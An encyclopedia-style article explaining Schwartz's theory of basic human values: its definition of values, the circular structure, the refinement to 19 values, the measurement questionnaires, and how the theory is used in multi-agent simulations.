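# Schwartz's theory of basic human values and its use in multi-agent systems

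## What does Schwartz mean by a value?

Schwartz's theory of basic human values is a social psychology theory about what people treat as important in their lives. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has developed it since the late 1980s, at first with Wolfgang Bilsky. The theory holds that people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence, but differ in how much weight they give each. It also holds that some of these values go together in practice while others conflict, so one can draw all ten as a circle. Psychologists and survey researchers use the theory to compare people and countries. Computer scientists have since used it to give simulated people and software agents a basis for their choices.

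A modeller may use only Schwartz's list of ten values, or may also use the ranking, the circle or the survey data that researchers have collected with his questionnaires. The word "value" has several unrelated uses, so readers need to know what Schwartz means by it before they can judge what any of these parts adds to a model.

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, lists five features of values on which he finds wide agreement among earlier writers. A value is a belief, concerns desirable end states or modes of conduct, transcends specific situations, guides how people select or evaluate behaviour, people and events, and is ranked by importance relative to other values. Schwartz himself defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance", that serve as guiding principles for a person or other social entity.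 His definition covers only goals, while the consensus version also includes modes of conduct. This difference goes back to a disagreement with his predecessor Milton Rokeach, described below.

Later texts keep the definition but rearrange the features, and the differences in their number matter little. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2003) lists six features, adding that values are closely linked to feeling and that the trade-off among competing values guides action. *Basic Human Values* (Schwartz, 2006) returns to five, keeping the link to feeling but not listing the trade-off separately. A short restatement by Schwartz from 2022 again lists six.

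### The features, one at a time

Suppose Anna, an accountant, notices a wrong figure in a report that a colleague has already sent to a client. She can tell their manager, speak to the colleague privately, or say nothing.

Calling a value a *belief* means that Anna thinks something is worth having or upholding, and could put that into words. Schwartz gives security and independence as examples of values, and thirst and a preference for blue ties as examples of things that are not. He does not say which feature of values excludes which example, but thirst is a bodily need, not a belief. It would make Anna reach for a glass of water whether or not she had any view about the worth of drinking. Values do develop partly from needs, because people turn their bodily needs, along with the demands of dealing with others and of keeping a group going, into goals they can talk about, and those goals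 are the values.

The belief is tied to emotion. Schwartz writes that people for whom independence is important become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it. If Anna cares about honesty and her manager tells her to forget about the figure, one would expect her to be angry, because the situation has activated that value.

Values differ from traits because they concern *desirable goals*. Anna may be timid and avoid awkward conversations. Timidity is a tendency in her behavior, and she does not have to consider it good. She can value honesty very highly and still say nothing. Her silence is poor evidence about her values, because it could come from timidity or from a wish to protect her colleague.

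The requirement that a value *transcend specific situations* rules out more than any other requirement. For example, Anna's firm may expect its staff to report errors in client work on the same day. This is a norm, a group's expectation about what its members should do in a given situation. It doesn't apply when a friend asks Anna for her opinion of his novel, but honesty applies in both cases. If she dislikes the firm's error-reporting form, that is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. If she wants to finish the accounts by Friday, that is a goal, but it is too narrow to be a value. Schwartz suggests that narrower aims, which other psychologists study as "personal projects" or "life tasks", may express values in one domain of life.

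Surveys that mix these levels can mismeasure values. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item questionnaire by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who put self-expression and quality of life first. Clarke and colleagues found that replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people were classed as materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. People's deepest priorities are unlikely to depend on which item a survey includes, so the answers partly reflected the state of the economy.

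Values also serve as *standards* for judging as well as choosing. Anna can use her concern for honesty to decide what to do, and to judge the colleague if he knew about the error or a manager who wants to hide it. A preference for blue ties isn't a standard in this sense, because she could choose her own ties by it without thinking less of people who wear red ones.

In his 2022 restatement, Schwartz says that people are rarely conscious of their values when making everyday decisions, and that they become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value but harm another. On most days, Anna sends out accurate reports without thinking about honesty. A program that calculates a score from its values before every step may reproduce the choices people make, but it is probably not an accurate model of how they make them.

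The last of the five features is the *order of importance*. Anna and her colleague may both care about honesty, success and a quiet life, but act differently because they rank them differently. Schwartz treats this as a further difference from norms and attitudes, because people's values form a system of priorities that characterises them as individuals. The order need not be strict. Schwartz prefers to have people rate each value separately, partly because a forced ranking makes them choose between values they consider equally important. Rating also lets them mark a value as one they would rather not promote at all, which a ranking cannot do. Schwartz adds that people facing a choice are usually only loosely aware of contradictions between their values.

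### The trade-off

The order of importance matters partly because an action usually affects more than one value. In Schwartz's example, attending church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. In Anna's case, conformity (meeting others' expectations) is a reason to tell the manager, and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people, including a client she has never met) may be another. Benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) is a reason to spare the colleague.

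In Schwartz's theory, how much a value influences an action depends on how relevant it is to the action and how important it is to the person. If Anna prizes a value but nothing in the situation brings it up, it will have little effect on what she does. Schwartz describes this in words and not as an equation, so anyone writing a program that chooses this way has to decide how to combine relevance and importance.

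The case also shows how coarse the ten basic values are. Anna would probably describe her problem as honesty against loyalty. Schwartz places both of these specific values under one basic value, benevolence, along with being helpful, forgiving and responsible. The conflict she feels most sharply therefore can't be described in terms of the ten basic values, and an artificial agent that has one number for each of them could not represent it.

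Inferring values from opinions is risky because different values can lead to the same opinion. Schwartz considers a survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for the country. This person may be tolerant and intellectually open, as the answer suggests, but may also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. A researcher could in principle get around this by asking many opinion questions across many areas of life and looking for consistent patterns, though there may not be any. Schwartz instead asks more directly how important the values are to the respondent.

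### What Schwartz took from Kluckhohn and Rokeach

Much of Schwartz's definition is older than his theory. In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable, explicit or implicit, that belongs to an individual or a group and influences which means and ends of action people select (quoted in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*). Schwartz keeps desirability, influence on choice, and the idea that a group can have values, which appears in his phrase about a person "or other social entity". Kluckhohn's sentence, however, does not mention an order of importance.

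Rokeach, a social psychologist, did build his work on such an order. His 1973 survey contains two lists of 18 values, and respondents rank each list by importance. The first list holds *terminal* values, which are end states such as equality or a world at peace, and the second holds *instrumental* values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient. Schwartz's research began with these values. Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) had 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany rate all 36 as guiding principles in their lives, and still classed the values as terminal or instrumental. Schwartz and Bilsky (1990) reported that this division distinguished values in all their samples.

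By 1994 Schwartz had abandoned this distinction. His new survey still listed nouns and adjectives separately, but when he analysed how people's ratings correlated, he found no sign of the division. He thinks the earlier results were probably due to the way people use a rating scale. Respondents may use the numbers slightly differently on each list, which would make items from the same list seem related regardless of their meaning. To counter this, the new survey has people pick out and rate their most and least important values on each list before they rate the others.

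Schwartz also has a better, conceptual argument. Rokeach had accepted that people can treat a terminal value as a means to another. Conversely, someone who ranks being helpful as important regards helpfulness as an end worth fostering. Changing the adjective to a noun therefore turns the instrumental value into a terminal one. In 1989, Weishut tested whether such a change of wording matters by asking 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, 16 of which appeared in both forms. The importance ratings were virtually the same for both wordings, as were the correlations with the teachers' attitudes and backgrounds. This is one sample from one country, but it tests the disputed point directly and suggests that Rokeach's division reflects differences in wording more than differences between values.

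Schwartz replaced "mode of behavior or end-state" in Rokeach's definition with "goals" and classified values by the kind of motivation each goal expresses. This classification produced his ten basic values.

### Two other senses of the word

The encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* explains that, for economists, objects have value and people have preferences. The goods with the highest value in this sense are both scarce and highly desirable. The sum that the wrong figure costs Anna's client is a value in the economists' sense, but Anna's honesty is not.

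In Schwartz's definition of a value, "desirable" means desirable to the person or group that holds the value. Moral philosophers, by contrast, often use "value" to mean what is truly good, whatever anyone thinks of it. Schwartz's list includes power, whose goals are social status and control or dominance over people and resources. Someone who lives by power has a value in his sense even if everyone else deplores it. Similarly, a finding that people everywhere recognise benevolence would be a fact about people, and would not settle whether anyone, or any machine, ought to act on the values that people report.

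### Why builders of artificial agents want values

A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous software agents that act in a shared environment, such as the programs that steer a fleet of robots around a warehouse. An agent-based model is a simulation in which a modeller specifies many individual agents, lets them interact, and observes what happens to the group. In both cases the builder has to decide what makes an agent prefer one action to another, and cannot write a separate rule for every situation. Values in Schwartz's sense are general, so the same few values apply even in situations that nobody foresaw, whereas norms and attitudes are too narrow for this. If values are also stable, a modeller who sees the group change can look for the cause in the agents' interactions rather than in changes to their motives. And because values are ordered by importance, the modeller can make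 agents differ by giving the same values different weights.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) gives each agent ten numbers, each the relative importance of one of Schwartz's values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a whole society, with one shared meaning for each value and several possible orders of importance. It assigns every agent to one of those orders.

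A model can adopt Schwartz's definition but use only part of it. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) cites Schwartz's features of values, including that they can arouse emotion and be ordered by importance. Its agents track how well each of their values is satisfied, and they choose actions that improve this record or that set back as few values as possible. The second rule counts the values harmed without weighing their importance, so it favors an action that harms one value very important to the agent over an action that harms two values of little importance to it.

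## What are the basic values, and why do they form a circle?

Schwartz derives the ten basic values from three requirements that every person and society must meet. People must satisfy their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and ensure that their groups function and survive.

Conformity illustrates how the theory derives values. If people acted on every impulse, they would hurt one another, and their everyday dealings and groups would soon break down, so any society has reason to value restraint. Self-direction comes both from people's need as organisms to master their surroundings and from the need for some autonomy and independence when dealing with others.

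The table lists the values in their order around the circle. A value's neighbours are in the rows above and below it, and the last row is next to the first. Conformity and tradition share one position.

| Basic value | Defining goal | Requirement it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Biological needs, group survival |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | All three |
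| Conformity | Restraint of impulses and acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Coordinated interaction, group survival |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group survival |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | All three |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordinated interaction, group survival |
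| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Coordinated interaction, group survival |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological needs |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological needs |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Biological needs, coordinated interaction |

According to Schwartz, universalism emerges when people meet others from outside their extended primary group, recognise that groups depend on each other, and notice that natural resources are scarce. This account gives less reason to expect universalism everywhere than to expect hedonism, which depends only on bodily needs.

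Schwartz derives the ten values from the three requirements, but the requirements do not strictly imply that there are exactly ten. In his proposal for the European Social Survey, he says that the ten also cover the categories he found in earlier theories, in questionnaires from different cultures, and in religious and philosophical writing. The derivation matters most in the case of spirituality, which he considered as an eleventh value. The goal of finding meaning in life fits his definition of a value, but he doubted that it follows from the three requirements, and so he doubted that people in all cultures would recognise it.

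Some of the ten values seem similar. Achievement means showing success in particular dealings with others, whereas power means holding a dominant position in the wider social system. Benevolence and conformity can lead to the same helpful act. Anna, the accountant, might cover for a sick colleague because she cares about him, which is benevolence, or because refusing would get her into trouble, which is conformity.

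### How ten values become a circle

Schwartz assumes that pursuing any one of the ten values affects the others, and these effects may be psychological, practical or social. Someone who seeks personal success is likely to neglect people who need help, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Someone who accepts inherited customs is likely to hold back from novelty, so tradition tends to conflict with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both involve behaving in ways that one's close group approves of.

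He then identifies a motive that each value shares with its neighbours. Universalism and benevolence both put the good of others above selfish interests. Benevolence and conformity both involve behaviour that keeps close relationships going, while benevolence and tradition both involve devotion to one's own group. Conformity and security both protect order and harmony, while tradition and security both preserve arrangements that make life predictable. People who seek security or power try to avoid uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. Power and achievement both bring esteem and a sense of superiority. Achievement and hedonism both centre on one's own satisfaction, while hedonism and stimulation both bring satisfaction through pleasant excitement. Stimulation and self-direction both involve an interest in novelty and mastery. Self-direction and universalism both involve relying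 on one's own judgement and being at ease with human diversity, which closes the circle.

The ten values divide a continuum, much as colour names divide a colour wheel. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and the motives of two values conflict more the further apart they are on the circle. An item near a boundary, such as being loyal, may therefore look like benevolence in one survey and conformity in another without contradicting the theory. Items that shifted between opposite values would be a much more serious problem for it.

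Four groups of values, called higher-order values, form two opposing pairs that summarise the circle. *Openness to change* (self-direction and stimulation) opposes *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition) because independence and readiness for new experience conflict with order, self-restriction and resistance to change. *Self-enhancement* (power and achievement) opposes *self-transcendence* (universalism and benevolence) because pursuing one's own success or dominance conflicts with concern for others.

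Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement because it shares a motive with each of its neighbours, stimulation and achievement. Researchers who need four non-overlapping groups have to assign it to one side, split it, or leave it out. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) report in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that hedonism lay closer to openness to change in about two thirds of samples, so assigning it there is the better default.

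Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the circle because both involve subordinating oneself to what others expect. In his 2006 overview, Schwartz explains that conformity means deferring to people one sees often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose demands may change, while tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs laid down in the past. Tradition lies further from the centre because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side. An earlier version of the theory did not place tradition outside conformity, but Schwartz revised it when survey results contradicted it.

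In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) gives two further principles behind the order. The first is whose interests a value serves. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly concern how people pursue their own interests, and the other five mainly concern how they relate to others, with security and universalism on the boundary. The second is how a value relates to anxiety. People pursue conformity, tradition, security and power partly to cope with an uncertain world, whereas hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express motives free of anxiety. Achievement can do both, since success may calm people's fears or confirm their sense of competence.

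Each principle cuts the circle in half along a different line, which helps to explain why some values are neighbours even though they belong to different groups among the four higher-order groups. Security is mainly social and power is mainly personal, for example, but both protect people against threat. Self-direction and universalism are both values of growth.

### What the circle does not rule out

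The circle describes how values relate to each other, not which ones matter most. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* distinguishes value structure, the relations among values, from value hierarchy, their order of importance. Someone who values power most and someone who values universalism most have opposite hierarchies, but both can fit the same structure.

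The oppositions between values are tendencies across many people. People who give achievement more weight than their other values tend to give benevolence less weight, but an individual could still rank both highest. A modeller who forbids an agent from giving high weights to two opposed values therefore assumes more than Schwartz claims.

The oppositions also concern relative importance. Some people rate nearly every value as important and others rate only a few that way, and this difference alone makes most ratings rise and fall together. Schwartz reports that raw scores for universalism and security have a weak positive correlation, which turns negative once researchers remove each person's general tendency to rate high or low. So people who care about universalism may still consider security important, but they tend to rate it lower than one would expect from their ratings overall.

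Schwartz also makes a stronger claim, that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, "but not in a single act". *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* likewise states that one act can promote neighbouring values but cannot promote opposing ones at the same time. This is hard to believe as a rule without exceptions. A teacher who wins an award for getting her weakest pupils through an exam has succeeded by social standards and helped people she sees every day. Schwartz's milder wording from 1994, that seeking success is *likely* to obstruct helping others, allows for cases like hers.

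Schwartz and colleagues caution that the distances between values may be unequal, so the circle doesn't show exactly how strong each conflict is. Two values drawn opposite each other are not necessarily the pair that conflicts most.

Individuals may also fit the circle to different degrees. *Value incoherence precedes value change* relates these differences to research on personality coherence, or how well a person's traits, goals and life story fit together. Earlier studies linked high coherence to well-being and to pursuing goals more successfully. If people do differ in this way, some will hold combinations of priorities that should be rare according to the circle.

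### The predicted rise and fall

Schwartz also uses the circle to predict how values correlate with any variable related to them, such as age, voting or a hobby. Neighboring values should have similar correlations with that variable, and the correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle from the most positive to the most negative.

A behaviour that serves the goals of stimulation will probably also serve hedonism and self-direction to some extent, because each shares part of its motive with stimulation. It will serve more distant values less, and work against those on the far side of the circle. Schwartz gives the example of adopting new practices, such as going online in the early 2000s. Valuing stimulation, hedonism and self-direction goes with readiness to adopt them, while valuing conformity, tradition and security goes with reluctance.

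The correlations below are invented to show what such a result could look like for all ten values.

| Basic value, in order around the circle | Invented correlation with readiness to adopt new practices |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | +0.30 |
| Self-direction | +0.24 |
| Universalism | +0.10 |
| Benevolence | −0.05 |
| Conformity | −0.20 |
| Tradition | −0.26 |
| Security | −0.15 |
| Power | 0.00 |
| Achievement | +0.08 |
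| Hedonism | +0.21 |

The numbers fall from stimulation to tradition, then rise through security, power, achievement and hedonism back to stimulation, with one peak and one trough. If the figure for achievement were +0.28, it would be higher than the figure for hedonism and would break this order. Schwartz regards such deviations as informative because they give researchers a reason to look for special conditions. Here, the new practice might involve an expensive device that people buy to show that they are successful.

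The predicted pattern, with a single peak and a single trough, is unlikely to arise by chance. If conformity and tradition count as one position, the circle has nine positions, and only one in 315 possible arrangements of nine different correlations would fit the pattern.

Researchers often describe the expected pattern as a wave, and a simple model shows where the wave comes from. Give each value an angle θ on the circle. Let X be a person's score on one of the two oppositions and Y the score on the other, and assume that X and Y are uncorrelated. If the person's relative score on a value is X cos θ + Y sin θ, plus a remainder unrelated to the outside variable, then the covariance of that value with the variable is

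A cos(θ − φ),

where φ is the direction on the circle in which the variable points and A is the strength of the relation. If scores on all the values vary equally, the correlations follow the same curve. It peaks at φ and reaches its lowest point exactly opposite.

Schwartz's own prediction is looser, since it specifies only the order of the correlations. In his example, universalism correlates most positively with voting for a left-wing party, and security most negatively. Only benevolence and the conformity–tradition wedge lie between them on one side of the circle, while five values lie between them on the other. A steep fall on one side and a gentle one on the other could produce this pattern, but a smooth wave over evenly spaced values could not.

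Real correlations show a similar pattern. Sagiv and Schwartz asked 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel how ready they were for social contact with Israeli Arabs. They expected universalism to have the most positive correlation with readiness, because it involves tolerance for people who live differently, and tradition the most negative, because contact exposes people to other customs. Schwartz reports correlations of 0.40 for universalism and −0.41 for tradition. Along the shorter path around the circle from universalism to tradition, benevolence (0.13) and conformity (−0.19) fell in the expected order. Along the longer path, self-direction was at 0.32, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power were all between 0.05 and 0.12, with achievement slightly out of order, and security dropped sharply to −0.31. The order held almost perfectly, but the curve was far from a smooth wave. It is therefore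 safer for modellers to use the order of the values than exact angles.

### From ten values to nineteen

Because the values form a continuum, their number is partly a matter of choice. In 1992, Schwartz called his division "arbitrary" and said that a better one might replace it. In 2012, he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values.

The researchers wanted the finer division because a broad value can hide which of its parts matters. Security covers both one's own safety and the stability of society. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany separated the two and found that concern for a stable society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not. Self-direction also correlates with openness, one of the five broad traits that personality psychologists measure. The researchers reanalysed earlier data and found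 that independence of thought, not independence of action, accounted for this link.

To find the new boundaries between values, Schwartz and his colleagues asked whether the definition of each value contained more than one idea. They then checked whether those ideas were distinct in earlier survey data from 83 countries.

| Original value | Values in the refined theory |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance of people unlike oneself; concern for equality and justice; protection of nature |
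| Benevolence | Caring for members of one's group; being a dependable member of it |
| Conformity | Obeying rules and laws; not upsetting other people |
| Tradition | Preserving traditions; humility |
| Security | Personal security; societal security |
| Power | Dominance over people; control of resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
| Achievement | Achievement |
| Hedonism | Hedonism |
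| Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Self-direction | Independent thought; independent action |

The researchers did not split a value just because its definition had several parts. Stimulation covers excitement, novelty and challenge, but these did not separate in the data, so it remained one value. Achievement was not split either, though they narrowed it to success in the eyes of others and dropped the reference to competence. Health, which had counted as part of security in earlier surveys, had no stable place on the circle and might mean different things in different cultures.

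Face and humility are the real additions, since each lies on a border between other values. Face combines the status people seek through power with the safety from humiliation they seek through security. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence, because people may give up their own interests either to comply with expectations or out of concern for others. The old definition of tradition did not mention humility, although the old questionnaires included it in the tradition score.

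Shared motives also determine the order of the narrower values. Independent thought lies next to tolerance, since both require intellectual openness, and independent action lies next to stimulation. The two kinds of independence also have different conflicts, because insisting on traditional ideas mainly limits independent thought, while always following rules mainly limits independent action.

The researchers are less sure of some placements. Dependability lay near conformity in the earlier data, but they placed it beside universalism because they thought that being a dependable group member takes active self-confidence. They call the position of protecting nature uncertain. They now give tradition its own place between obeying rules and societal security, but consider it equally plausible that tradition lies outside both, as it previously lay outside conformity. Their first test of the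 19 values, in ten countries, largely supported the proposed order.

The older theory of ten values is still useful alongside the newer theory of 19. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* points out that a study's aims determine how finely to divide the circle, and *Human Values Across the Lifespan* treats the four higher-order values as made up of the ten basic ones. Researchers get from 19 values back to ten by combining neighbours, such as the two kinds of security. Tradition is an exception because its old score included humility, and the new circle places the two forms of conformity between tradition and humility. Recovering the old value therefore means combining two that are no longer neighbours.

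A finer division would only partly help an agent in Anna's position. In the earlier data, being honest grouped with being helpful and forgiving (caring), while being loyal grouped with being responsible (dependability). An agent with 19 values could therefore have separate numbers covering honesty and loyalty, which an agent with ten could not. But caring and dependability are neighbours on the circle, and in the theory neighbouring values are compatible, so it gives no reason to expect the conflict Anna feels between them.

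## How are values measured, and does the circle appear in the data?

Most research on the theory relies on two questionnaires that Schwartz developed. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), people rate value words, and in the later Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they compare themselves with short descriptions of other people. Both give a score for each of the ten basic values, and researchers use the correlations between the answers to check whether the values form a circle.

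### Words and portraits

The SVS has 56 or 57 items, depending on the version. Each item pairs a word or phrase with a short explanation, such as "social justice" with "correcting injustice, care for the weak". Respondents rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Seven of the nine points lie above zero because people consider most values important and would use only the top few points of a symmetrical scale.

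Many people find it difficult to rate their own values. Schwartz reports that elderly respondents and those with little schooling struggled with the abstract terms, and that some respondents could not express their values as numbers. Few people spend time thinking about what matters most to them, so even willing respondents may answer imprecisely.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures what people value without ever mentioning values. One portrait begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and adds that she likes to do things in an original way. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by picking one of six options, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Someone who feels very similar to this woman gets a high score for self-direction. Schwartz's team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and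 Israel understood every item.

Respondents compare the portrait with themselves so that they focus on the one or two goals it describes. If they compared themselves with the portrait, they might think of everything about themselves that it leaves out and overlook a real similarity in values.

The European Social Survey (ESS) had room for only 21 items on values, while the full Portrait Values Questionnaire has 40. Schwartz proposed a short form with three portraits for universalism and two for each of the other values, which takes about five minutes. The ESS codes "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so unless a programmer reverses the codes, agents built from the data will have the respondents' priorities backwards.

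The survey's methodologists objected to putting two sentences in one item, because someone who wants an exciting life but dislikes taking risks would not know which half to answer. Schwartz replied that people did not feel that a one-sentence item described a real person. The methodologists tested this in a pilot study by splitting three items in half. After they corrected for measurement error, Dutch respondents' answers to the two halves correlated at between 0.85 and 0.95, so the halves measured nearly the same thing, but joining them did not make the answers more reliable. Schwartz's later questionnaire for the 19 narrower values uses one sentence per item.

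When Israeli students filled in both the SVS and the PVQ, the correlation between their two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Each value correlated more strongly with its counterpart on the other questionnaire than with any other value there. So the PVQ measures much the same ten values as the SVS, though a person's score on one is only a rough guide to their score on the other.

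### Correcting for how people use the scale

Some people tend to rate everything high or low, which affects the PVQ too. A centred score adjusts for this by subtracting a person's average over all values from their score for one value. In an invented example where 6 means "very much like me", Anna's average is 5.0 and Tom's is 3.0.

| Basic value | Anna, raw | Anna, centred | Tom, raw | Tom, centred |
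|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 6 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Conformity | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tradition | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Security | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Power | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Achievement | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Hedonism | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Anna's raw score for achievement is higher than Tom's, but achievement is only of average importance among her values, while Tom ranks it highest, together with benevolence. If a promotion required each of them to sacrifice some other value, the theory gives more reason to expect Tom to take it, because a value's importance relative to competing values guides action. Centring the scores shows this relative importance.

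A person's ten centred scores always add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth, and a regression that includes all ten has no unique solution. Centring also pushes correlations downwards. Suppose all ten centred scores have the same variance *s*² and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their sum is 10*s*² + 90*rs*². This must be zero because the sum is always zero, so *r* is −1/9, or about −0.11. Ten unrelated values would therefore look slightly opposed after centring.

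This effect is unlikely to produce the circle. It would lower all the correlations by a similar amount, so it would not explain why power ends up further from universalism than from achievement. Schwartz and colleagues also used uncentred answers for the maps in their 2012 study, and most of the expected order still appeared.

Centring also removes real differences along with habits of answering. Anna may care more about everything than Tom does, or she may just tend to give high ratings. Her answers alone can't show which is true, and centring assumes the second. Schwartz prefers to leave the ratings unchanged and include each person's overall average as an extra variable in the analysis. That suits a researcher who wants to relate values to voting or age, but a modeller who needs ten numbers for each agent will usually have to centre.

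### From correlations to a map

To test the circle, researchers draw a map of the questionnaire items. They first correlate every pair of items across all respondents, which gives 210 correlations for the 21-item ESS form. A program then places the items as points on a flat surface and moves them until, as nearly as possible, items with higher correlations lie closer together. This method, called smallest space analysis, is a type of multidimensional scaling.

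Suppose looking for adventure correlates at 0.4 with wanting fun, at 0.1 with wanting success and at −0.3 with following rules. The point for adventure should then lie nearest to fun, further from success and furthest from rules. Only the order of the correlations matters, not their exact size. A flat map can rarely match this order for every point, so the program also reports how much the distances depart from the correlations.

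The researcher then tries to draw boundaries so that each region holds all the items for one value and no others. When each value has only two items, one rule Schwartz suggests is that the line joining them should not cross the line joining another value's items. Because boundaries may bend, a researcher who knows where they should run has some freedom in drawing them.

The order of the regions is a stricter test. Schwartz counts how many swaps of neighbouring values it would take to turn the observed order into the predicted one. For example, if hedonism appeared between stimulation and self-direction, one swap would correct the order. Ten values can be arranged in a circle in 181,440 different orders, and an order that needs fewer than five swaps is closer to the prediction than 99 out of 100 random orders.

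Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test of the boundaries between values. The researcher specifies in advance which items reflect which value, and a program estimates how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. The program also estimates how strongly the values correlate after removing random error in the answers. If two values correlate at close to 1, the questionnaire has not measured them separately, even if a researcher can draw a clear line between them on a map.

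### The main tests

Schwartz published the first large test of the ten values in 1992, using the 56-item SVS in 20 countries. In his later proposal for the ESS, he cited 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, and reported that the same basic structure had appeared across them. Ten years later, he and his colleagues had mapped 344 samples from 83 countries, 255 of them with the SVS and 89 with the PVQ.

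Factor analysis also supported the theory, at least with the SVS. Schwartz and Boehnke analysed two sets of 23 samples from 23 countries, using 46 items whose meaning had been stable across cultures. They confirmed the ten values and their order. They also found other ways to group neighbouring values that were as legitimate as the usual four higher-order values. One would expect this if values form a continuum, and it means that the four groups are a convenient summary, not natural kinds.

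Researchers have also checked whether the ten values leave anything out. In 18 countries, local researchers added survey items they thought were important in their culture but missing from the original. Schwartz's team assigned each new item to one of the ten values in advance, and the items correlated with those values as expected. Schwartz concludes that they revealed no additional basic value. He also argues that a missing value would leave an empty area on the map, and he found no extensive empty areas.

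In the British and Dutch pilot of the ESS form, the map of items had a large gap between power and security. Schwartz traced it to the short questionnaire, which had dropped the items that usually filled this area, and he rewrote two portraits to bring back the ideas of a strong state and of respect from others. In the next test, with 11,128 people in six countries, the large gap was gone. All 21 items fell in the region of their own value, and only tradition was slightly out of place. Some improvement was to be expected, since Schwartz had changed the items after looking at the pilot map. But five of the six countries had not been in the pilot, so he could not have tuned the wording to their responses.

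The 2012 study tested the division into 19 values with a new 57-item questionnaire, answered by 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The first factor model did not fit well enough, so the researchers dropped nine items and moved one to a different value. The revised model's fit was acceptable for samples that used a six-point answer scale and slightly worse for those that used an 11-point scale, which had much more missing data. On the maps, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region in 80% of the samples, and the four higher-order values appeared in all 15.

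One prediction failed in all 15 samples. In the theory, universalism lies next to self-direction and benevolence next to conformity, but universalism and benevolence had switched places, except for the tolerance part of universalism in three samples. The same reversal had appeared, at least partially, in 58% of 112 earlier samples that used the 40-item PVQ, but not in SVS studies before 2000.

The researchers have no definitive explanation. They suggest that protecting nature has become a social norm and a matter of safety, which would move universalism closer to conformity and security. Another possible explanation is that the new benevolence items leave out honesty, forgiveness and responsibility, which sound more traditional. If so, the position of a value depends partly on which items represent it. In either case, the reversal stays within self-transcendence and leaves the opposition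 to power and achievement intact. A modeller therefore has good reason to rely on the broad oppositions, but less reason to rely on the order of neighbouring values.

In a later comparison, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) counted the samples of at least 150 people in which the map separated the values. The full set of ten appeared less often than earlier results suggested. Reliability here means how closely the items for one value agree with each other, with 1 being perfect agreement.

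| Questionnaire | Samples | All ten values separate | At least eight separate, plus a mixed pair of neighbours | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 49 | 30% | 76% | 0.61 |
| PVQ, 40 items | 97 | 44% | 88% | 0.64 |
| PVQ, ESS form | 71 | 79% | 96% | 0.57 |
| PVQ, revised for 19 values | 90 | 80% | 92% | 0.77 |

In seven out of ten SVS samples, at least two values were not clearly separated. The ESS form does well even though it is the shortest questionnaire and has the lowest reliability, and its samples probably account for much of this. Every ESS sample had more than 1,000 people from a relatively developed country, while most of the others had between 150 and 300 people and came from all over the world. Schwartz notes that both large samples and economic development are associated with clearer separation. The revised PVQ did about as well without those advantages, separating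 all 19 values in 65% of samples. This is better evidence for the 19 values than the 2012 study, where the researchers chose the final items using the same data they then mapped.

### The average order of importance

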